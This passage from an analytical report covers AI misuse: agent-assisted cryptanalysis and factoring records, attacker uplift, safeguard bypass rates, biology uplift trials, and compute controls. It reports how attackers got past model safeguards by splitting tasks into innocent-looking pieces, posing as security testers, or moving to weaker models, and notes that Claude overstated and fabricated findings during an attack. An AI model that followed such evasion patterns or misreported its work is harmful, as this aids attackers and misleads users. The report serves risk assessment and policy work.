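Both $100,000 figures are for projects that succeeded, so spending that much does not guarantee a discovery. Anthropic calls the two results its strongest attacks to date, and its work on three other widely studied algorithms produced improvements of less than tenfold. HAWK was also a young scheme that had received far less scrutiny than AES. A buyer with a particular target would probably pay for some projects that find nothing useful.

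### Record factorisations on GPU clusters

AI agents also helped set two computing records in September 2026, but here queries were probably not the main expense. RSA, one of the world's most widely used encryption schemes, relies on the difficulty of finding which two prime numbers multiply to give a much larger number. In 1991, the company RSA Security published a list of such numbers as a challenge. *RSA-250 Factored* (Schneier, 2020) reports that factoring RSA-250, the 2020 record, took the equivalent of about 2,700 years on a single processor core, spread across tens of thousands of machines over a few months.

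Eric Lu, an engineer at Cognition, factored the next number, RSA-260, on 3 September. A member of the team behind the 2020 record told Scientific American, in *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?*, that he expected it to take about three times as much computation as RSA-250. Lu used about 4,900 GPU-days, according to kjfriedo's report on the Czech technology site Root.cz, *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*. Lu valued the computing at about $414,000, or roughly $3.50 per GPU-hour. The main computation took around two weeks, so about 350 GPUs were running on average.

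Lu's technical account, published on 9 September, describes how Devin agents helped write and optimise the GPU code, tune its settings and organise the computation. The software used a known algorithm and no new mathematics, but Lu estimated that it cut the cost of the most expensive stage about tenfold. Scientific American had initially reported that Lu had apparently not used AI.

The record lasted 16 days. Weis used Claude to find the factors of an even larger number on 19 September, and announced them in *RSA-896* (2026). *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that the work took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. *Claudeが2048台のGPUで因数分解したRSA-896の話* (technews, 2026) reports that Weis, who works at Anthropic, ran the job at low priority on as many as 2,048 of the company's GPUs, using time left over between regular jobs. At Lu's price per GPU-hour, 30 GPU-years would cost roughly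 $900,000. The job would cost much less for someone who already owned idle GPUs, but few people have a thousand of them.

These records are weak evidence about what a beginner could do with an agent. Lu had already worked on large factoring problems, and in 2019 found a factor of a number with more than 25 million digits. An expert engineer might have written the same GPU code without AI, but more slowly. The agents saved skilled people programming time, but those people still needed a cluster.

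Longer keys remain much harder to break, and neither record threatens RSA-2048, the usual minimum in current practice. According to technews, Weis considers the older 1024-bit keys vulnerable to many organisations with data-centre GPU fleets. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that in November DeepMind's agents, working with cryptographers, found two ways to make attacks on these keys cheaper. AI can therefore reduce the cost of conventional computing as well as the cost of programmers.

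### Which barriers remain

| Project | Cost and time | What people contributed | Checking the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-step network simulation | about £65 per attempt | an explicit target and network access | counting completed steps |
| HAWK | about $100,000; 60 hours | project management by a computer scientist | running the attack |
| Weakened AES | about $100,000; roughly a week | a scaffold and a handful of messages | several hundred hours of human work |
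| RSA-260 | computing worth about $414,000; two weeks for the main run | an engineer experienced in factoring | one division |
| RSA-896 | about 30 GPU-years; ten days | a researcher with access to a company's GPUs | one multiplication |

Specialist knowledge is the barrier that has fallen most unexpectedly. In both of Anthropic's main projects, the person directing the model lacked expertise in the relevant branch of cryptography. They did have technical training and experience of working with AI agents, so the results do not extend to people who lack both. But a manager's skills, such as dividing up work and noticing when a team has given up too soon, seem to be more useful than they used to be.

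The ability to judge results has lost less of its value. It matters little when a computer can test the answer, because a user can pay for many attempts and keep the one that works. When only an expert can recognise a correct answer, more attempts give the expert more to read. Anthropic's researchers report that they spent most of their time over several months on verification, and they expect human checking to become a bottleneck in academic cryptography. Falling token prices will worsen this imbalance between producing answers and checking them.

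Most individuals still can't afford work at the scale of the HAWK project, though companies, universities and governments can. If prices fell at Roodman's rate, $100,000 of queries would cost less than $8,000 after a year. That is plausible for repeating a known kind of result with a cheaper model, but less so for the hardest task that models can do at any given time, which will usually need the newest model and a great many tokens.

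The world has enough chips for one customer to run many agents. Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could support between 33 million and 171 million frontier-model agents at once, or billions of agents based on efficient open models. A thousand frontier-model agents would use at most 0.003% of that capacity. However, the customer has to outbid others for it and stay within any limits the provider sets. Tasks such as factoring need their own computing cluster, which more agents cannot replace.

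The people in these cases also had unusually good access. AISI tests models for the British government, Anthropic's researchers used their own company's model, and Lu used an agent that his employer makes. Someone with a new account would pay similar prices per token, but the provider might refuse the request, notice the pattern of use or withhold the model.

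## Who becomes more dangerous when access is cheap?

Cheap access to a frontier model makes people more dangerous if it supplies something they lacked. A harmful project takes knowledge, labour, materials and a motive. Queries can supply much of the knowledge and, now that models work as agents, much of the labour. They supply no materials and few motives. According to the NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), AI is unlikely to fundamentally change the goals of hostile actors.

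### What different attackers lacked

| Actor | Main shortage before | What queries add | What may still stop them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | knowledge | instructions, working code, troubleshooting | clumsy hands, missing materials, wrong answers they can't recognise |
| Skilled criminal | time | many attacks at once, help with unfamiliar systems | well-maintained defences |
| Organised group | specialists | engineering and analysis it could not hire | hardware, materials, testing |
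| State | little except specialists' time | faster work on a larger scale | its own policy, other states' defences |

A model's uplift can be large in relative terms but small in absolute terms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model raises a novice's chance of completing an attack from 0.1% to 0.4% and a state team's from 50% to 60%. The novice's chance has quadrupled but risen by only 0.3 percentage points, while the state team's has risen by 10 points. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reasons similarly that, with biological weapons, states may gain less relative to what they could already do, but even modest improvements could matter more when combined with specialist staff, proprietary data and advanced laboratories.

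A model can also increase the number of capable attackers or extend what the best attackers can do. A beginner who uses an agent to break into an unpatched server adds to the number, because experts could always have done it. The attack that Claude Mythos Preview found on the HAWK signature scheme extended what the best can do, because nobody had known of it. Defenders know how to patch the server, so their difficulty is the number of attackers, but they may have no defence ready for a new technique.

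In May 2025, the NCSC predicted in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* that the two effects would reach different people. It judged that only highly capable states would soon use AI's full potential in advanced operations. Skilled criminals would get around models' safeguards and sell AI tools as a service, which would improve novices' abilities "from a low base". It also thought fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely by 2027. Four months later, a state group automated most of an espionage campaign, and by September 2026 Anthropic was reporting that lone individuals were working the same way.

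### How many harmful users would remain?

A simple formula separates the questions:

Harmful users = people with access × share with malicious intent × share who get past safeguards × share who then succeed

Suppose a billion people have access, one in a million of them is malicious, and safeguards stop 99% of those. Ten of the 1,000 malicious users then get through. If half of the ten succeed, five people do harm. If one in a hundred succeeds, the expected number is 0.1. A safeguard that stops 99% of malicious users may therefore not be enough for a harm that a single person can cause. But the evidence for each of these assumptions is weak.

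The number of accounts is a poor guide to how many people have access. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes a single account that relayed requests for more than a dozen unrelated customers. Other attackers used API keys stolen from legitimate customers. Counting accounts can also overstate access, because many of the billion users may only ever use models too weak for the harm in question.

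Nobody has measured the share of users with malicious intent, which must vary greatly from one harm to another. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) analyses 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026. One person can hold several accounts, but these are only some of the bans at one provider, and their number is already close to the example's 1,000 malicious users worldwide. One in a million is therefore probably too low for cybercrime. There is no comparable count of people who want to start an epidemic.

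The 99% figure is ambiguous because a safeguard that stops 99% of attempts does not stop 99% of people. A user with an independent 1% chance on each attempt has a 63% chance of getting through within 100 attempts. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) quotes Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, as saying that attackers using older open-weight models can start a new session and try again. A provider can cut a user's attempts short by quickly banning the account, at least until the user opens another.

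The last share has to exclude people who would have succeeded without a model. A skilled criminal who uses one may only have saved a week.

Multiplying the four numbers could give a misleading result even if each estimate is good, because skilled people are probably better both at getting past safeguards and at using what they obtain. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 malicious users are skilled, and 10% of them get past the safeguards and 40% of those succeed. Of the other 950, 0.5% get past the safeguards and 1% of those succeed. About ten people still get through, about half of them skilled, and about two succeed. Multiplying the average rates for all 1,000 users would give only 0.3 successes.

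If the shares for intent and for getting past safeguards could each be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the estimate of ten people getting through could be anywhere from 0.1 to 1,000. The formula is more useful for estimating the effect of a change. For example, halving the share who get past safeguards halves the result, but only among people who have to use a model with safeguards.

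### Cyberattacks with less labour

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage operation by a group it considers to be sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Investigators confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

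The operators built a framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It divided each attack into technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own and gave them to several instances of Claude. The operators also told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. Claude then mapped networks, looked for weaknesses, wrote exploit code, tested credentials and sorted the stolen data by value. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

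Anthropic estimates from the pace and volume of requests that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. If staff time were the only limit, a team that does the other 10% to 20% could run five to ten times as many operations. The real gain must have been smaller, because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting credentials that didn't work. The group relied overwhelmingly on standard open-source tools. It already had expertise and mostly gained labour from Claude.

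By 2026, smaller groups and individuals were working the same way. Anthropic describes a French-speaking hacktivist who worked alone, ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys, and took about 140,000 records from a political campaign platform, including people's political opinions. Suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters extortion group went from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A Chinese-speaking espionage group that included two undergraduates targeted about fifty organisations. One of its automated workflows found more than a dozen possible new vulnerabilities in network equipment in a month.

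Anthropic's conclusion that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers" goes further than these cases support. One of the students had interned at a security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another. The hacktivist had built a custom scanner to find exposed keys. These were capable people who would once have needed colleagues. Anthropic also chose the cases because they were notable rather than typical.

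The 832 banned accounts include more ordinary misuse. Of these accounts, 67.3% used AI to write malware or do similar preparation, and 6.5% used it for lateral movement, which means moving through a network after breaking in. The least skilled users employed about 16 distinct techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, so the number of techniques is no longer much help in identifying who is behind an attack. The share of accounts that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. This is consistent with a real increase in ability, but it could also come partly from changes in what the company detected. The sample also includes only accounts with enough detail to analyse.

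Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* describes JadePuffer, a 2026 attack in which one hacker used agents to automate most of a ransomware operation, from writing exploit code to negotiating with the victim. A researcher at Sysdig, the security company that found it, said that someone with no ransomware skills could potentially do the same. But an analyst at another company, Expel, noted that the model may have made up the bitcoin address in the attack, and that the attacker had not encrypted the data in a way that allowed recovery. A criminal who can't catch those mistakes can still do plenty of damage without ever collecting a ransom.

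Organised groups have often lacked engineers. Anthropic found a cell in northern Yemen that already had hardware and used Claude Code in place of software engineers to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The cell used separate instances of the model to write code, do research and review the code, and it hid its purpose by splitting the work across sessions. Safeguards blocked many but not all of its requests. The cell test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong.

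A government can be short of engineers too. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reports that a single consultant in Bamako used Claude to build a system that monitored about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic believes the consultant was working with Mali's intelligence service. Mali's government had access to the phone networks and a reason to watch them, and Claude made it possible for one person to do the engineering.

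AI helps states with large cyber forces work faster. A Russian espionage group had AI agents check whether security products had flagged its malware and, if so, rebuild it until it was no longer flagged. Such states were already the main threat to important systems. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that in the year to May 2026 the NCSC handled more than 200 incidents affecting Britain's critical infrastructure and the organisations around it, and believed about three quarters were linked to states.

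All the provider data are limited because Anthropic sees only the misuse of its own models. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) points out that more sophisticated attackers may choose open-weight models or other providers to avoid monitoring, so the data probably understate what the most capable attackers are doing. Anthropic's figures also cannot show how the number of attacks worldwide has changed. Agencies that hear from victims are better sources for that.

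### Is a faster version of an old attack a new danger?

On 24 November 2026, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, attributes the rise to agentic offensive frameworks, which let a model run an attack step by step. Their makers designed them to test defences, but attackers have combined them with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The NCSC found that the frameworks work faster and search more thoroughly than people, and cost little to run at scale. It also found that they exploited no new weaknesses and gave attackers nothing a typical attacker could not already obtain.

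CrowdStrike is tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents. CyberScoop reports that one attacker gave an agent the name of a healthcare organisation in Argentina and asked it to find a way in, without telling it how. After 90 minutes, the agent had found and exploited a well-known type of database flaw.

Much of this supports the sceptics. If most misuse only speeds up known methods, defenders already have the remedies, and the NCSC believes that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. The attacks are also easy to detect, at least until someone designs a stealthier framework. Some of the rise may have occurred because victims now recognise and report AI-assisted attacks more often.

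Attackers can do more harm by working faster and on a larger scale, even if they find no new vulnerabilities. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports the argument of NCSC chief executive Richard Horne that the danger comes from old vulnerabilities that organisations have tolerated for too long and attackers can now find and exploit on a vast scale. Suppose 2% of organisations have a well-known, easily exploited vulnerability. A criminal who can probe 50 organisations a month by hand would find one victim. With agents that probe 5,000, the same criminal would find 100. Small organisations that were never worth a skilled attacker's time become worth attacking. A break-in that takes three hours can also be over before anyone at the organisation has read the first alert.

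Horne's side has the stronger argument about harm. The sceptics are right about the remedy, since patching known flaws protects against both fast and slow attackers. But some recent cases involved new flaws. The French-speaking hacktivist used a previously undocumented weakness in WordPress, the website software, against at least four sites. The Chinese-speaking group found several unknown vulnerabilities in a major security product and confirmed them in its own laboratory.

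### Biology on paper and at the bench

In biology, models do far better on written tests than novices do in a laboratory with a model's help. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, writes that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) puts the best models' score on the Virology Capabilities Test at about 52% and experts' at about 22%. On *ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on computer-based tasks such as designing DNA fragments and programming laboratory robots, leading models matched or exceeded human experts.

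Novices do much better on biology tests when they have access to a model. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) recruited 10 people without a scientific background for written questions and 47 with scientific and programming experience for coding and agent tasks. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares the human trials published since 2023, puts those novices' gain in accuracy at 4.16-fold. The participants did everything at a computer. If the model can already produce the right answer, a novice can score well by copying it.

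The largest test of whether this carries over to physical work is a randomised trial run by the non-profit Active Site and reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial assigned 76 novices to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They received goals but no protocols for five tasks: accurate pipetting, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA.

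The main outcome was completing the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%). Among people with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% of those without, and they succeeded about six days sooner. People with models also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that a model makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

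This is good evidence against a very large effect in mid-2025, but only weak evidence against a moderate one. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, but so few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Experts had also underestimated the difficulty. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the results came out. Their forecasts averaged 12% without models and 27% with them.

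The participants' behaviour helps to explain the gap. The models gave usable instructions for growing cells but often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and reagents for assembly, and beginners could not spot the errors. Participants with models ordered their first materials sooner but were no more likely to order the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because sterile technique and the look of healthy cells are easier to learn by watching. Over the eight weeks, participants with models came to see them as less useful, while those without became more convinced that models would have helped.

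Smaller trials are inconclusive. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* compares trials including a 2024 exercise with 15 teams, which found no significant uplift in planning, and two laboratory pilots, one with eight people and one with ten. A trial of two 2025 models reported uplift of 2.53-fold for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70-fold for Sonnet 4.

The newest trial appeared in November in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection. Novices had five hours to plan the laboratory reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, using either Reflection's model or Kimi K3. No group worked without AI, so the trial tested only whether one model helped more than the other. The sample was small, the result was not statistically significant, and nobody tried out the plans. Reflection has begun laboratory trials of more capable models.

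No one has yet published a laboratory trial of the 2026 frontier models as large as Active Site's. Anthropic says its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology, but that it can no longer say the same of its current models. A null result for a mid-2025 model therefore offers little reassurance about its successors.

### Materials, hands and institutions

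Even with a perfect adviser to supply the plan, a project may still need the right materials and successful laboratory work, and its chance of success can't exceed the chance of completing both. Suppose, for illustration, that a lone novice has a 10% chance of getting the materials and then a 5% chance of completing the laboratory work. Perfect planning then gives at most a 0.5% chance of success. For the ten people who got past safeguards in the earlier example, that comes to at most 0.05 expected successes, which is small but not negligible if each success could start an epidemic.

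The researchers in Active Site's trial supplied the laboratory and an inventory of reagents, which removed the first of these barriers and made the trial easier than a real attempt. It was harder in other ways, because participants had eight weeks, could not ask anyone for help, and could not study outside the sessions. A group that was willing to take longer and had one trained member would be in a much better position than any of them.

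*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* distinguishes between actors. Lone individuals gain information and troubleshooting help but still have to do the physical work. Organised groups can pool skills and equipment to act on the same information. Insiders already have authorised access to laboratories, so a safeguard on the model stops less of what they could do.

The biological misuse that providers have disclosed fits this pattern. The users in all five cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report were working scientists rather than novices, and several had links to state-supported research. One spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals, using older and weaker models because the safeguards on the stronger ones would have blocked the work. Another had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox,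 in about an hour. The application described access to high-containment laboratories. These scientists had skill and apparently materials, and the model saved them time. The five cases are weak evidence of how many novices attempt misuse, since the classifiers are meant mainly to keep novices away from known weapons.

It is unclear whether any of the scientists meant harm, and Anthropic does not claim that they did. The same experiment can help develop a vaccine or a weapon, and the people doing it may not know which it is for. Most of the thousands of researchers in Biopreparat, the Soviet Union's biological weapons programme, believed they were doing basic or defensive research.

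## What can controls on chips, cloud computing and training runs achieve?

Anyone who misuses a model depends on the people who made the chips, rented them out, trained the model, stored it, released it and opened the user's account. Any of them could have refused, and the owner of whatever the user attacks can still defend it.

| Point of control | Who holds the gate | Rough number | What they can see | Can they reverse a decision? |
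|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | designers, factories and exporters, under government licences | a few designers and factories, many resellers | buyer, quantity, destination | no, once the chips have shipped |
| Cloud computing | companies that rent out chips | a handful of giants, dozens of smaller firms | customer, type of chip, hours used | yes, at any time |
| Training run | the developer | about a dozen near the frontier | data, methods, test results | yes, until the weights leave its control |
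| Stored weights | the developer and the cloud companies that host the model | about a dozen developers, a few hosts | who opens or copies the files | no, once an outsider has a copy |
| Release decision | the developer's management | about a dozen | results of tests before release | yes for a hosted model, no for published weights |
| Account | the provider and its resellers | dozens | name, payment, history of use | yes, though the user may open another |
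| Request | the provider, through its safeguards | dozens | the request and the answer, rarely the purpose | no, once the answer is sent |
| Eventual target | owners of computer systems, suppliers of laboratory materials | millions | the attack or the order itself | seldom |

Only a few companies control the early stages of AI development, such as the sale of chips, but they know little about what their customers intend. An exporter who receives an order for 10,000 chips can't tell whether the buyer will use them to train a language model or to recommend videos. A hospital under attack knows what is happening, but there are far too many hospitals for a government to supervise each one's defences.

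### Why training is easier to supervise

A frontier training run is large, slow and hard to hide. An Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip, performs about 8.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP an hour at a quarter of its peak speed. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP therefore takes about 112 million chip-hours, which cost about $250 million at $2.25 each. To finish in 90 days, a developer needs about 52,000 chips. The chips exchange results constantly, so developers want them in one large, closely connected cluster. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) cites an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide had more than 10 megawatts of capacity, enough for a large training run at the time. Only a minority of them held AI chips.

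Counting chips would not be enough to find such a run. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that computing power equivalent to about 16 million H100s was in operation at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of it. A cluster of 52,000 chips is about a third of one per cent of that total. A regulator would need to know who has used a large connected block of chips for months, and the company renting it out already has that information in its billing records.

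Even OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips from other companies. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent an entire data centre from its competitor xAI. Google and Meta own most of their chips, so checks on rented computing would largely miss them.

### Customer checks at cloud companies

Banks have to identify their customers and report suspicious transactions. Egan and Heim proposed that the US government require something similar of companies that sell access to large amounts of compute. Their scheme would work as follows:

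1. The government sets a threshold in total FLOP, initially around the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, and reviews it regularly with the industry.
2. The provider converts each customer's chip-hours into FLOP. It sets warnings below the threshold, for example at 50% and 80%.
3. Before a customer crosses the threshold, the provider collects the company's registration details and the names of its directors and ultimate owners, checks them against government registries, and asks what the computing is for.
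4. The provider compares the customer with risk profiles that the government has drawn up. Warning signs include a place on a US restricted list, unclear funding, or a request for far more compute than today's leading models need. The provider reports any match.
5. The provider keeps records and watches for changes in use. It cuts off customers who don't complete the checks, and any others that the government orders it to drop.

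Suppose the threshold is 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly GPT-4's total, and a customer rents 10,000 H100s. If the chips run at a quarter of peak speed, the warnings come on days 47 and 75, and the customer crosses the threshold on day 94. But billing records show how long the customer had the chips, not how fast they ran, so a provider that assumed full speed would put the crossing on day 24. The difference may not matter much in practice. Egan and Heim expect orders of this size to go through a sales team, so the provider would know about them before the work began. They also expect most customers to be either far below or well above the threshold.

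The provider never has to look at the customer's code or data, which makes the scheme easier for the industry to accept but also limits what it can detect. Training a model and serving one to the public can both use thousands of chips, and a customer can lie about which it is doing. Egan and Heim suggest that the way the chips are networked would help distinguish the two. Their proposal does not cover the computing used to answer queries.

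An AI developer might also evade controls by dividing a project among several cloud companies or buying through shell companies. Similarly, when US banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000, some customers broke up their deposits, and Congress eventually made this a crime. To catch developers doing this, cloud providers would have to compare customer lists, which competition law may restrict. Egan and Heim point to a cryptographic method, private set intersection, that lets two companies find the customers they share without revealing the others. This evasion is harder for a developer than for a money launderer because a single training run is technically awkward to divide among providers, though the experiments that precede it are much easier to divide.

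The checks would have little effect without enforcement. US regulators did not enforce the banks' reporting duties between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. Checks on banking customers are expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial-crime compliance in 2022. Checks on compute customers would cost far less, because few of them buy enough to need checking.

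The US government has proposed its own customer checks but has not put them into effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that administers export controls, proposed them in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). According to the law firm Baker Botts, the rule would have required cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers and to tell the government when foreigners used their services to train large models that could assist malicious cyber activity. It was broader than Egan and Heim's proposal in covering small foreign customers but narrower in exempting American ones.

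Industry groups opposed the Commerce Department's proposed rule. The i2Coalition, which represents internet infrastructure companies, asked the department to reconsider it in April 2024. In January 2025 President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind the proposal. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, still listed the rule as proposed in March 2025, and the department has apparently neither finalised nor formally withdrawn it since.

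Congress has considered a milder measure. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) reports that two members of the House introduced a Cloud Security Act in June 2026, which would allow cloud companies to report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. Because reporting would be voluntary, a company that prefers not to know who its customers are could do nothing.

### Chip exports and remote access

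The US has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but for four years Chinese companies could still rent the use of those chips abroad. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, traces this gap to an advisory opinion of January 2009, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that export rules did not cover computing capacity supplied through the cloud. The bureau reaffirmed this in 2014, before anyone was training large language models.

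Egan and Heim argued in 2023 that rented chips are easier to control than exported ones. A chip that reaches China stays there, and its owner can combine it with others, whereas a cloud company can see how much computing a customer uses and cut that customer off. Egan and Heim still opposed a complete ban on Chinese customers because they thought it would cost American companies business and encourage China to develop alternatives.

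In November 2026 the US extended its chip controls to remote access. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to an overseas data centre if the exporter knows that the centre will supply significant computing to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The requirement also applies if a data centre takes on such customers after receiving the chips. Officials will review applications case by case. The rule took effect on 19 November, and data centres that already served such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence.

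The rule also requires a licence for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a note from another law firm, puts the threshold for a significant volume at 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 scores about 989 × 16, or 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. This limit is strict for training a frontier model, because 760 H100s running at a quarter of their peak speed would take 20 months to perform 10²⁵ FLOP and 17 years to perform 10²⁶.

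The threshold restricts running a model much less than training one. It allows three or four racks of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips, a newer and faster type. Epoch AI estimates that one such rack can produce about 400,000 tokens a second, so three or four could produce over a million. The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several that work together as one. A company could therefore rent as much again from an unconnected data centre, which would help it answer more queries but be little use for a single training run.

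The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts for social media users. These run on the same kinds of chip as language models, so a data centre has to find out what its customer is doing, which Egan and Heim had warned can be difficult to verify. The rule also requires data centres to investigate who owns and controls their customers. In effect, the US now has a form of customer checks for overseas data centres, meant to keep computing from particular countries. It has no equivalent for finding out who is training a frontier model within the US.

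Controls on chips have both loosened and tightened. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* ended the presumption that officials would refuse licences for certain chips bound for China, and introduced case-by-case review instead. In May, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig notes, the bureau stressed that Chinese-owned companies need a licence even when they operate outside China. These decisions affect which countries can build frontier models in quantity, but they have little effect on a criminal who has an account to use an existing model. Whether governments should also license queries to American models is a separate question.

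### Compute thresholds in law

Some laws place duties on the developer instead of its suppliers, and use training compute to decide which developers they cover.

| Law | Threshold | Main duties | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | notify the European Commission; test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave; reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; protect the model from theft | August 2025 |
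| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | 10²⁶ FLOP | publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ FLOP | similar to California's, with 72 hours to report an incident | January 2027 |

Both American states require only developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework. None of the three laws requires a developer to ask permission before training. On the assumptions used above, a training run at the European threshold costs about $25 million and one at the American threshold about $250 million. A well-funded start-up might therefore have duties in Europe but none in California.

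The number of models above a fixed compute threshold grows quickly. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its data above 10²⁶ FLOP. It projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. From its less aggressive scenario to its more aggressive one, the projections range from about 10 to 80 for 2027 and from 61 to 528 for 2030. The count includes only notable, publicly known models and treats all versions from one original training run as a single model, so a regulator that counted each version separately would have many more to deal with.

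These projections may be too high. The central scenario assumes that the compute used for the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year. At that rate, the record would have passed 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in July 2026, but the largest known run was still Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶. Companies may have trained larger models without disclosing them. If they have not, fewer models will cross the threshold than Epoch AI expected, although smaller developers can still reach it.

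Regulators can keep the number manageable by raising the threshold, but this works against its purpose. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today will take only 10²⁵ in about two years. A regulator worried about that ability should therefore lower the threshold, while one that wants to supervise only the leading companies should raise it. Egan and Heim recognise both reasons for changing the threshold, and add that society may become better at coping with a given level of AI, which would be another reason to raise it. They recommend regular reviews, but regulators would still have to decide which aim matters more.

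### Is training compute a good measure of danger?

Compute measures how much arithmetic went into a model, which is only loosely related to the harm the model can do. Egan and Heim acknowledge that some less advanced models, which did not need a huge cluster to train, already raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons. A developer can also make a small model more capable by training it on a larger model's answers or by using more computation for each query. Conversely, Grok 4 was trained with a record amount of compute but was not markedly better than smaller models.

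Supporters of thresholds reply that compute only has to work as a first filter, and that tests of a model's abilities should then decide how much further scrutiny a model above the threshold needs. A developer can estimate compute before training begins, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until training is at least partly done. An auditor can check the amount of compute against bills. A threshold also spares university groups and small companies the cost of proving that their models are harmless. Epoch AI adds that training compute correlates with performance on benchmarks.

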